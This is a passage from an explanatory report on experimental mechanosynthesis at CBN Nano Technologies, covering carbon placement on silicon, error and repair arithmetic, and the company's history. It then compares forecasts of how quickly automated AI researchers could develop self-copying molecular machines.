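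An STM does not identify elements directly, so the team had to infer that the new features were carbon. The images match simulated ones, and the tool's own imaging changes as expected when it has lost its carbon. The company also made carbon pairs another way. In *Electron-Induced Formation of C₂ on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026) used electrons to strip the hydrogen from acetylene and ethylene molecules attached to bare silicon. Each molecule has exactly two carbon atoms, and the stripped molecules took up the same bridging position, which makes a mistaken identification less likely.

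No other laboratory seems to have replicated any of this work. To do so, a laboratory would need the company's unusual molecules and a microscope that can heat and hold the silicon probes. The company has filed patents and keeps its data private, though it says it will consider reasonable academic requests.

### Changing one atom in the tool

Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that the same tool left its carbon behind on bare silicon in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. As a result, the team could rarely make a planned pattern of more than about five steps.

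Its calculations gave little guidance. The calculated strength is 5.213 eV for the bond between carbon and germanium in the tool, and 5.184 eV for the new bond between carbon and silicon. The gap of 0.03 eV is smaller than the typical error of good DFT methods. Taken at face value, it suggests that the silicon bond would break first and the carbon would come away with the tool. Cowie and colleagues calculated a similarly small gap in the same direction, but in their experiments the carbon stayed on the silicon more than nine times in ten.

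Blue and colleagues wanted a tool that would only remove silicon, so they replaced the germanium atom with carbon. This raised the strength of the bond inside the tool to 5.488 eV, about 0.3 eV more than the bond to silicon. They also shortened the legs to reduce the number of ways the molecule could stand. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 trials at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. With no failures in 163 trials, the true failure rate is probably below 2%.

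| Task | Silicon surface | Temperature | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | Covered in hydrogen | 4 K | 27 of 28, 20 on target |
| Place a carbon pair | Covered in hydrogen | 4 K | 184 of 197 |
| Extend a pair to four carbons, beside another pair | Covered in hydrogen | 4 K | 45 of 49 |
| Place a carbon pair | Bare | 4 K | 107 of 197 |
| Remove a silicon atom, redesigned tool | Bare | 4 K | 63 of 63 |
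| Remove a silicon atom, redesigned tool | Bare | 77 K | 100 of 100 |

The redesign shows how thinking can save experiments. The chemists could not trust a predicted gap as small as 0.03 eV, so they chose a molecule with a predicted gap of 0.3 eV, which was large enough to trust. It is unclear how many other designs they tried first.

### A hundred steps in a row

If n steps each succeed independently with probability p, the chance that all of them succeed is pⁿ. At 93% per step, 100 steps all succeed about 0.07% of the time, or about once in 1,400 attempts.

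| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 48% | 0.07% | Practically never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Drexler's proposed arm has about 4 million atoms, so building it would take about 2 million steps if each step added a pair of carbon atoms. If 93% of the steps succeeded, the arm would contain about 140,000 mistakes.

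These figures assume that nobody repairs anything, but the inverted STM lets the operator inspect every step. Let e be the chance of an error and c the share of errors that the operator repairs. The chance that a step leaves an error behind is then

e × (1 − c)

If 7% of placements fail and nine in ten errors are repaired, 0.7% of placements leave an unrepaired error, and a sequence of 100 succeeds about half the time. If 99 in 100 errors are repaired, it succeeds 93% of the time. If the operator could undo every failure and try again, 100 placements would take only about 108 attempts. A modest success rate is therefore tolerable if most mistakes are visible and reversible.

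Some of these errors can be repaired. The redesigned tool occasionally dislodged a second silicon atom, which stayed on the surface, and Blue and colleagues removed it with another tool. Barrera and colleagues found that they could sometimes move a misplaced gap in the hydrogen back to the right atom. A badly placed carbon pair would probably be harder to fix, because strong bonds hold it down. Of the 351 attempts in the four carbon steps, 24 failed. In nine of those, the tool took a hydrogen atom from a neighbouring site, which at least leaves a recognisable fault. Repairs are hard to plan for another eleven, which produced one-off results that the team couldn't explain.

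Speed is a separate problem. The microscope carries out one reaction at a time, and each molecule can deliver its carbon only once. If each placement took ten minutes, including the images, two million would take 38 years without a break. At one a second they would take 23 days, but the operator could no longer study each image, so software would have to recognise the failures and choose the repairs.

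Many probes working in parallel would help more, but they would be difficult to align. In the present microscope, the probe and sample are typically tilted by up to a degree relative to each other. A one-degree tilt would put one end of a millimetre-long row of probes about 17,000 nm farther from the sample than the other, while the operator adjusts the depth of each reaction in steps of 0.05 nm. Each probe would probably need its own height control.

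### What survived from the early designs

The working tool clearly descends from the one that Merkle and Freitas described in 2003. Both tools carry a pair of carbon atoms on a cage containing germanium, chosen because germanium holds a carbon atom less tightly than another carbon atom does. The operator leaves the pair behind by pulling the tool away.

The differences are mostly simplifications. In the old design, the carbon pair bridged two germanium atoms, and removing it was calculated to take 7.80 eV. The new tool has one germanium atom and one bond to break, which takes about 5.2 eV. Freitas's plan for making the old tool, which The Kurzweil Library dates to January 2004, also required a diamond handle on the back of each tip. The company's molecules don't need handles because they stay on the surface and the workpiece is moved to them.

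The old proposal also gave the operator no way to check whether the carbon had landed in the right place, or at all. *Mechanosynthesis*, an online encyclopedia article, explains that the operator was to position the tool by dead reckoning and rely on the bond strengths to ensure the right reaction. The new microscope's images show whether and where the carbon landed, and they may be a bigger improvement than the changes to the molecule.

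The company builds on silicon, which is easy to clean and image, rather than on diamond, which Moriarty's team tried without success. Its results therefore leave the 65 reaction sequences for diamond-like structures that Freitas and Merkle published in 2008 largely untested.

### Seventeen years

The company's history goes back to at least 2008, when the chemist Damian Allis joined its forerunner, Nanofactory Corporation. Allis now manages the company's modelling group and writes the blog Somewhereville. In a post there, *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry*, he recalls that the group's academic papers stopped in 2011 and patent applications replaced them. One of these applications (Canadian Intellectual Property Office, 2018) goes back to a US application of November 2016. It describes making tips in bulk by chemistry and putting several on a "presentation surface". Much of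 the present arrangement therefore existed on paper nine years before the first results appeared.

Canadian Bank Note, which prints banknotes and passports, bought the business soon afterwards, in 2017 according to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science* or in 2018 according to press reports from 2019. It hoped to make security features that nobody could counterfeit. In July 2019 the Government of Canada promised 40 million Canadian dollars towards a project costing 220 million, according to its *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader in nanomanufacturing* (2019). In US dollars, that is still roughly 40 times what the Nanofactory Collaboration's members had contributed in ten years.

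Gordon McKechnie, a senior executive at Canadian Bank Note, thought money had been the obstacle. He told Henderson (2019), in *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification*, that people had discussed the idea since the 1950s but "no one has been prepared to throw the money at it". According to Ottawa Business Journal's *Ottawa nano-tech firm lands $40M from feds to manufacture better bills*, he expected the company to establish whether the idea was possible "within the next year or two". The paper on hydrogen appeared more than six years later. The company may have had results earlier and kept them private, so each publication date is only the latest possible date for that success.

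The team spent some of those years on the probe. They first tried to make a flat silicon probe inside the microscope, by pushing the tip into the sample and passing a large current through it. Barrera and colleagues report that this took "anywhere from a few hours to a month" and gave little control over the result. They now etch the probes in advance and heat them to 1,200 °C for five minutes, which cleans and flattens the end. They can repeat this on the same probe at least a dozen times.

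Finding that recipe took experiments. Heating to 1,100 °C for 30 seconds left bumps tens of nanometres high. Tall, thin probes pinched off near the end or collapsed, for much the same reason that a thin stream of water breaks into drops. Physicists have understood that effect since the nineteenth century, so with better thinking the team might have ruled out the thinnest probes in advance. They would still have had to test how hot and how long to heat the others.

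The tools also took time to develop. The first one the company published, in August 2025, was a single germanium atom with four short arms, three to hold the surface and one pointing up. It was much simpler than the cages in the company's patents, and it didn't yet transfer anything to a chosen site. Allis wrote that the work was partly about "identifying where one should start walking in the first place". The later cage molecules needed their own synthesis, which the company's chemists described in 2026.

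No public record shows how much of the 17 years went to design, chemistry, instruments and fundraising. Lack of money plausibly slowed progress before 2017. It explains much less after that, when most of the known obstacles were in making the molecules and the probes. But the company planned to hire 212 researchers and technicians for the project, so its money paid for thinking as well as laboratory work, and its spending can't show which took longer.

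Outsiders could see little of this work. In September 2023 the pseudonymous physicist titotal surveyed the field in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* and judged research on diamond mechanosynthesis "fairly dead at the moment". As far as titotal could tell, every publication on the Nanofactory Collaboration's list was theoretical. That was a fair reading of the papers, but CBN Nano Technologies had had about 70 staff in 2019 and was still working on it. One commenter replied that two or three private firms were pursuing the idea. Estimates of progress based on publications can miss years of work when a company prefers patents to papers.

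### Smalley's objections after the experiments

Allis writes that the experiments have resolved the feasibility debate. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article from a cryonics newsletter sympathetic to Drexler, is more careful. It finds substantial support for the claim that chemistry allows mechanical control of reactions, but says that tool reloading, automation, parallel operation and independent replication are still to come.

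Smalley's "fat fingers" objection fails for these reactions because a single molecule carries them out, with no need for extra fingers. "Sticky fingers" turned out to be a real problem, but one that designers can control. On bare silicon the original tool often failed to release its carbon, but on a prepared surface it nearly always succeeded. The redesigned tool uses the stickiness to pull silicon out.

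His last objection, that the list of reactions would be very short, still applies. The published reactions are removing hydrogen, removing silicon, placing a carbon pair and adding a second pair to the first. The longest carbon chain has four atoms, and nobody has built a solid part. The experiments also needed extreme cold, and the carbon placements have worked only at about 4 kelvin. A factory might be able to operate in the cold, but Drexler's estimates assumed room temperature and a million operations a second.

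### Could better thinking have got there sooner?

Much of the necessary equipment is old. IBM used an STM at about 4 kelvin to make its xenon letters in 1990, and by the mid-1990s physicists were using STMs to remove single hydrogen atoms from silicon. The idea of using a molecule to image the probe also had a precedent. In 2012 Joachim Welker and Franz Giessibl used a carbon monoxide molecule on a surface to image the front atom of their microscope's tip. A group that had combined these ideas around 2000, using silicon instead of diamond and a simple molecule instead of a diamond-handled tool, might have placed carbon atoms many years earlier. This possibility is the best evidence in this history that thinking limited progress.

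The work would still have taken time, because such a group would have had to make the molecules, find a reliable way to prepare probes and learn to recognise each outcome in the images. It would also have been surprised to find that one tool places carbon 54% of the time on bare silicon and 93% of the time on a prepared site. The calculated bond strengths are nearly the same in both cases, so they don't predict the difference. A good enough simulation of the whole approach and withdrawal might have predicted it. Cowie and colleagues have a simulation that reproduces their successful placements, but they published it together with the results, so they have not yet shown that it can do the harder job of predicting what a new tool will do before anyone makes it.

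## 2026: estimates of how fast automated researchers could develop nanotechnology

CBN Nano Technologies and its forerunner took at least 17 years to get as far as placing carbon atoms on silicon. Published guesses of how long the remaining work to reach molecular nanotechnology would take range from a week to 300 years.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Who does the research |
|---|---|---|---|
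| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1999 | No later than 2010 | Not specified |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2006 | About a week after an AI can solve protein folding | An AI that thinks a million times as fast as a person |
| Robin Hanson | 2013 | 100 to 300 years | People, in an economy growing at its usual pace |
| Ben Snodin | 2022 | 1 to 2% chance by 2040 | People, without transformative AI |
| titotal | 2023 | At least 60 years, if ever | People, at the 2023 pace |
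| Ajeya Cotra | Quoted in July 2026 | A year or two after AI takes over AI research | A vast population of superhuman AI agents |

The 1999 forecast has failed. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made it, and he later disowned his writing from those years, but other supporters had similar expectations. According to Yudkowsky, Drexler had been suggesting about 2015. The Nanofactory Collaboration later hoped to have its three basic abilities by 2023.

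Snodin, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, gave the most detailed forecast. He required machinery that can make its own weight in products within three days, at no more than $1,000 a kilogram. He put the chance that such a technology is possible at all at 20 to 70%. His 1 to 2% covers only futures in which it arrives before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. For futures in which the AI comes first, he multiplied the chance of transformative AI by 2040, the chance that the technology is possible, and the chance that the AI would then develop it by 2040:

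16% × 50% × 40% ≈ 3%

Someone who now gives transformative AI an 80% chance by 2040, and keeps Snodin's other two numbers, gets 16% instead. The 40% should probably rise too, since AI that arrived earlier would have more years to work. Snodin called all the original numbers very unstable.

### What the forecasters disagree about

The forecasts of titotal and Cotra can be compatible because they describe different researchers. Work that would take people 60 years would take two if AI made it 30 times as fast. The speed-up formula requires an r of about 15 for a 30-fold gain when half the work is physical and thinking takes almost no time. Someone could therefore accept both forecasts by believing that good thinking removes 14 of every 15 days of building, measuring and waiting.

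titotal doubted that. Simulations can take weeks on a supercomputer, and people have to order parts, prepare samples and find out what spoiled the last experiment. Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that disagreements about AI in general depend heavily on how far people expect human-level AI to speed up science, technology and manufacturing.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a figure between these positions. It predicts that AI will produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, even after allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment. At ten times the usual pace, titotal's estimate of 60 years would become six. But the paper's figure is an average over all technology, and the average could be that high even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. Applying it to nanotechnology requires a separate argument that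 nanotechnology is typical.

Other disagreements are about the chemistry, and faster AI would not settle them in advance. Snodin gave even odds that fast, stiff machines working in a vacuum could assemble complex products, and lower odds that they could do so cheaply. titotal guessed that if such factories are possible, they won't be made of diamond-like material. In the forecast Epoch AI quotes, Cotra assumes that some form of the technology is possible. If it isn't, no amount of thinking will produce it, though capable researchers might find that out sooner and build something else.

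All the dated forecasts in the table except Cotra's came before the laboratory results of 2025 and 2026. Those results weaken titotal's case, which rested partly on the claim that placing even one pair of carbon atoms on a surface had proved too hard. CBN has since done it on silicon. Snodin knew of CBN's project and thought microscopes were an unpromising route, but he also said that surprisingly quick progress with them was perhaps the most likely way his forecast would turn out too slow.

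Both forecasts should therefore move earlier, but only slightly, because the longest carbon chain made so far has four atoms and took the company many years. Cotra's quoted argument rests on what AI could do in general, so the new results hardly affect it.

### Define the technology, then the AI

In July 2026 Epoch AI proposed a way to make such forecasts easier to check. The forecaster picks a technology, defines it concretely, and fixes some assumptions about the AI, such as how many copies there are, how fast they think and what equipment they can use. The forecaster then estimates how long that AI would take to develop the technology, or what resources it would need.

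Epoch AI prefers this to forecasts of economic growth because a growth rate is little help in predicting when any particular invention will arrive. An economy could grow a hundredfold without anyone building a molecular factory.

Epoch AI suggests starting with something easier to imagine than a superintelligence, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts, to answer the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. If these AIs could develop nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. This method can more easily show that a short forecast is reasonable than rule one out. Even if the expert-level AIs would need 50 years, a smarter AI might find a route they would miss and need only five.

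### A solar panel that lasts one year

Epoch AI could think of only one public analysis of this kind. Its author is Damon Binder, a researcher with a doctorate in physics who works at Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* calculates how fast solar power could expand if robots did all the work. It starts from the energy payback time, P, which is how long a power system takes to generate the energy that went into building it. A system that puts all its energy into building more of itself can grow at a rate of at most 1/P, so

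shortest doubling time = P × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 × P

Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to survive decades outdoors. Binder's panel is a plastic film designed to last one year. Robots would roll it out over the ground and staple it down, much as farmers lay plastic sheeting over soil. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre. With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines included, the system generates the energy used to make it in about 10 days, so it could double every 7 days. Including the energy needed to build the factories lengthens this to 13 days, and production and construction delays lengthen it to 16.

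The calculation shows how fast a finished technology could spread, not how long it would take to invent. Binder allows for "decades of engineering advances". One catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, while his design requires it to last a year. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about this work. A forum user who reposted the interview objected that it shows that very fast growth is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is.

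Binder discusses atomically precise manufacturing only in a closing remark. He expects that nanotechnology would also take weeks to double, because it would have to store and transmit power under the same physical limits. He can't rule out a doubling time of several days if it used all its power where it was generated.

His method only partly applies to estimating development time. Reference books list the energy it takes to make a kilogram of aluminium, but not how many experiments it takes to find a new reaction, so an estimate for nanotechnology has to start from guesses.

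### An illustrative estimate in five stages

The following example applies Epoch AI's three steps to the microscope route. Its numbers are invented to show how the answer depends on the assumptions, and it is not a forecast.

The technology is a machine that builds a working copy of itself, to atomic specifications, from molecules that people supply. This is an easier target than Snodin's, because the machine may be slow and expensive. The AI consists of automated researchers who match the best human experts and think 100 times as fast. They start with the laboratories of 2026 and enough people to do the manual work, and they have money and permission. The work has five stages:

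1. More reactions: going from the four kinds published by June 2026 to a few dozen, including those that join carbon chains into a solid.
2. Higher reliability: raising the success rate from 93% per placement to 99.99%, counting repaired mistakes as successes.
3. Reusable tools working in parallel: reloading each tool after use and running thousands of them at once.
4. Working machine parts: building and testing bearings, motors and stiff arms.
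5. Machines that make machines: combining the parts, with controls and a supply of materials, into a system that can copy itself.

To be 95% sure that fewer than one placement in 10,000 fails, a laboratory must make about 30,000 placements in a row without a failure. That takes about seven months of continuous work at ten minutes per placement, or just over eight hours at one per second. Checking Merkle's target of one error in a billion the same way takes three billion placements, or 95 years at one per second. A thousand tools working in parallel could do it in 35 days, so laboratories would need to run many tools at once before they could verify the reliability that a large machine needs. Researchers could avoid much of this testing by thinking of designs that tolerate or repair more errors.

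Suppose that human researchers would need 60 years, to match titotal's minimum, and that half of this would be thinking. By the speed-up formula, each stage takes

time = thinking time / k + physical time / r

Here k, the gain in thinking speed, is 100. r, the factor by which good thinking reduces the physical work, is 2 under the cautious assumption and 10 under the generous one.

| Stage | Thinking, human pace | Physical work, human pace | Cautious (r = 2) | Generous (r = 10) |
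|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reactions | 4 years | 4 years | 2.0 years | 0.4 years |
| Higher reliability | 3 years | 5 years | 2.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Reusable tools in parallel | 5 years | 7 years | 3.6 years | 0.8 years |
| Working machine parts | 8 years | 6 years | 3.1 years | 0.7 years |
| Machines that make machines | 10 years | 8 years | 4.1 years | 0.9 years |
| Total | 30 years | 30 years | 15.3 years | 3.3 years |

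In both cases, the 30 years of thinking shrink to less than four months. Nearly all the remaining time is physical work, so the estimate depends mostly on r and the initial amount of physical work.

| Change to the assumptions | Cautious total | Generous total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 years | 3.3 years |
| Thinking is 1,000 times as fast, not 100 | 15.0 years | 3.0 years |
| Ten of the 30 physical years turn out to be thinking | 10.4 years | 2.4 years |
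| Physical work would take people 60 years, not 30 | 30.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Half a year of each stage can't be shortened | 16.6 years | 5.6 years |

Making the researchers another ten times faster would save about three months. Even if research could be divided up without limit, running more copies would save no more than that unless they also reduced the physical work. Raising r from 2 to 10 would save 12 years. Fixed delays, such as the time needed to synthesise a new tool molecule, hardly matter in the cautious case but add more than two years in the generous one. Finishing within Cotra's year or two would require an r between about 18 and 43.

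The evidence on r is mixed. Better software greatly reduced the number of protein designs researchers had to test, though it saved less calendar time. The A-Lab's software had an r of at most 5 for choosing recipes. Calculations didn't predict how differently CBN's tool would behave on two silicon surfaces, so r may be low for the early stages. Simulations describe finished machine parts much better. With an r of 2 for the first three stages and 10 for the last two, the total is 9.7 years.

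The last stage may take longer than that, because a bearing that works alone can fail inside a machine. Yudkowsky himself thought that Drexler had underestimated debugging. On the other hand, an AI much more capable than human experts might skip a stage or find a shorter route. The protein route that Drexler prefers would allow quicker experiments at the start, but it would add a stage for developing the missing chemistry between proteins and stiff materials, and nobody has a good basis for guessing how long that would take. Drexler gives no date for any of this in AI Prospects.

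The example also assumes that every stage succeeds. If a forecaster thinks there is only a 50% chance that such machines are possible, the ten-year estimate becomes a 50% chance of getting them in about ten years, and otherwise never.

### Whether robots and factories must come first

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) puts nanotechnology last in a sequence of three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through a phone camera and giving advice. Forethought guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold. In the second, robots take over the physical work and build more robots. In the third, as ordinary factories approach their limits, engineers have more reason to build smaller machines, which can copy themselves faster, and they eventually reach the molecular scale. Forethought adds that some kinds of research may not speed up until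 there is more physical infrastructure for experiments.

Forethought's figures give a rough idea of how long the robot stage would last. It tentatively estimates that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, though it also writes "a few years" in its appendix. It expects one to five doublings before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings and the first doubling takes a year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three a year and a half, the next three nine months, and so on. The total approaches six years however many doublings follow. If the first doubling takes two years, the total approaches 12.

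Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar starting speed by another method. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its output roughly every year. But the world has few robots to start with, so the first doubling of total output would take several years, and the first doubling of electricity generation would take about four.

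The early stages of nanotechnology don't need an economy like that. CBN got its results with people, microscopes and a chemistry laboratory. Automated researchers could direct technicians in many such laboratories long before robots were common. More industry would help them run thousands of experiments at once, which would require building thousands of microscopes that work near absolute zero.

Whether nanotechnology or plentiful robots come first therefore depends on r. In the generous case, the self-copying machine takes 3.3 years, which is less than the economy might need for its first doubling, so nanotechnology comes first. Forethought allows for this possibility. In the cautious case, robots come first and speed up the remaining work. If they make it five times as fast after six years, the remaining 9.3 years shrink to 1.9, and the total falls from about 15 years to about 8. How fast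 robots improve therefore matters a lot to a forecaster who expects little from better thinking.

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, about when AI systems could maintain and expand themselves without human labour. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median is 50 years. They mostly discuss robots, but Cotra thinks it is hard to give a low probability to a second path, in which a superintelligence directs people and machines in laboratories until they produce tiny self-copying devices. Lee grants that enough smart AIs would probably work something out, but thinks it might take decades.

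Lee also argues that much of the chip industry's knowledge is in its workers' heads. If they all disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on much of that knowledge by then, and that a capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. The point about training is plausible for chip factories, where automation is profitable. It is less plausible for nanotechnology, because very few people have ever placed carbon atoms with a molecular tool, and CBN keeps its data private. Automated researchers elsewhere would have to learn much of that skill at the microscope, though they would at least know to start with silicon.
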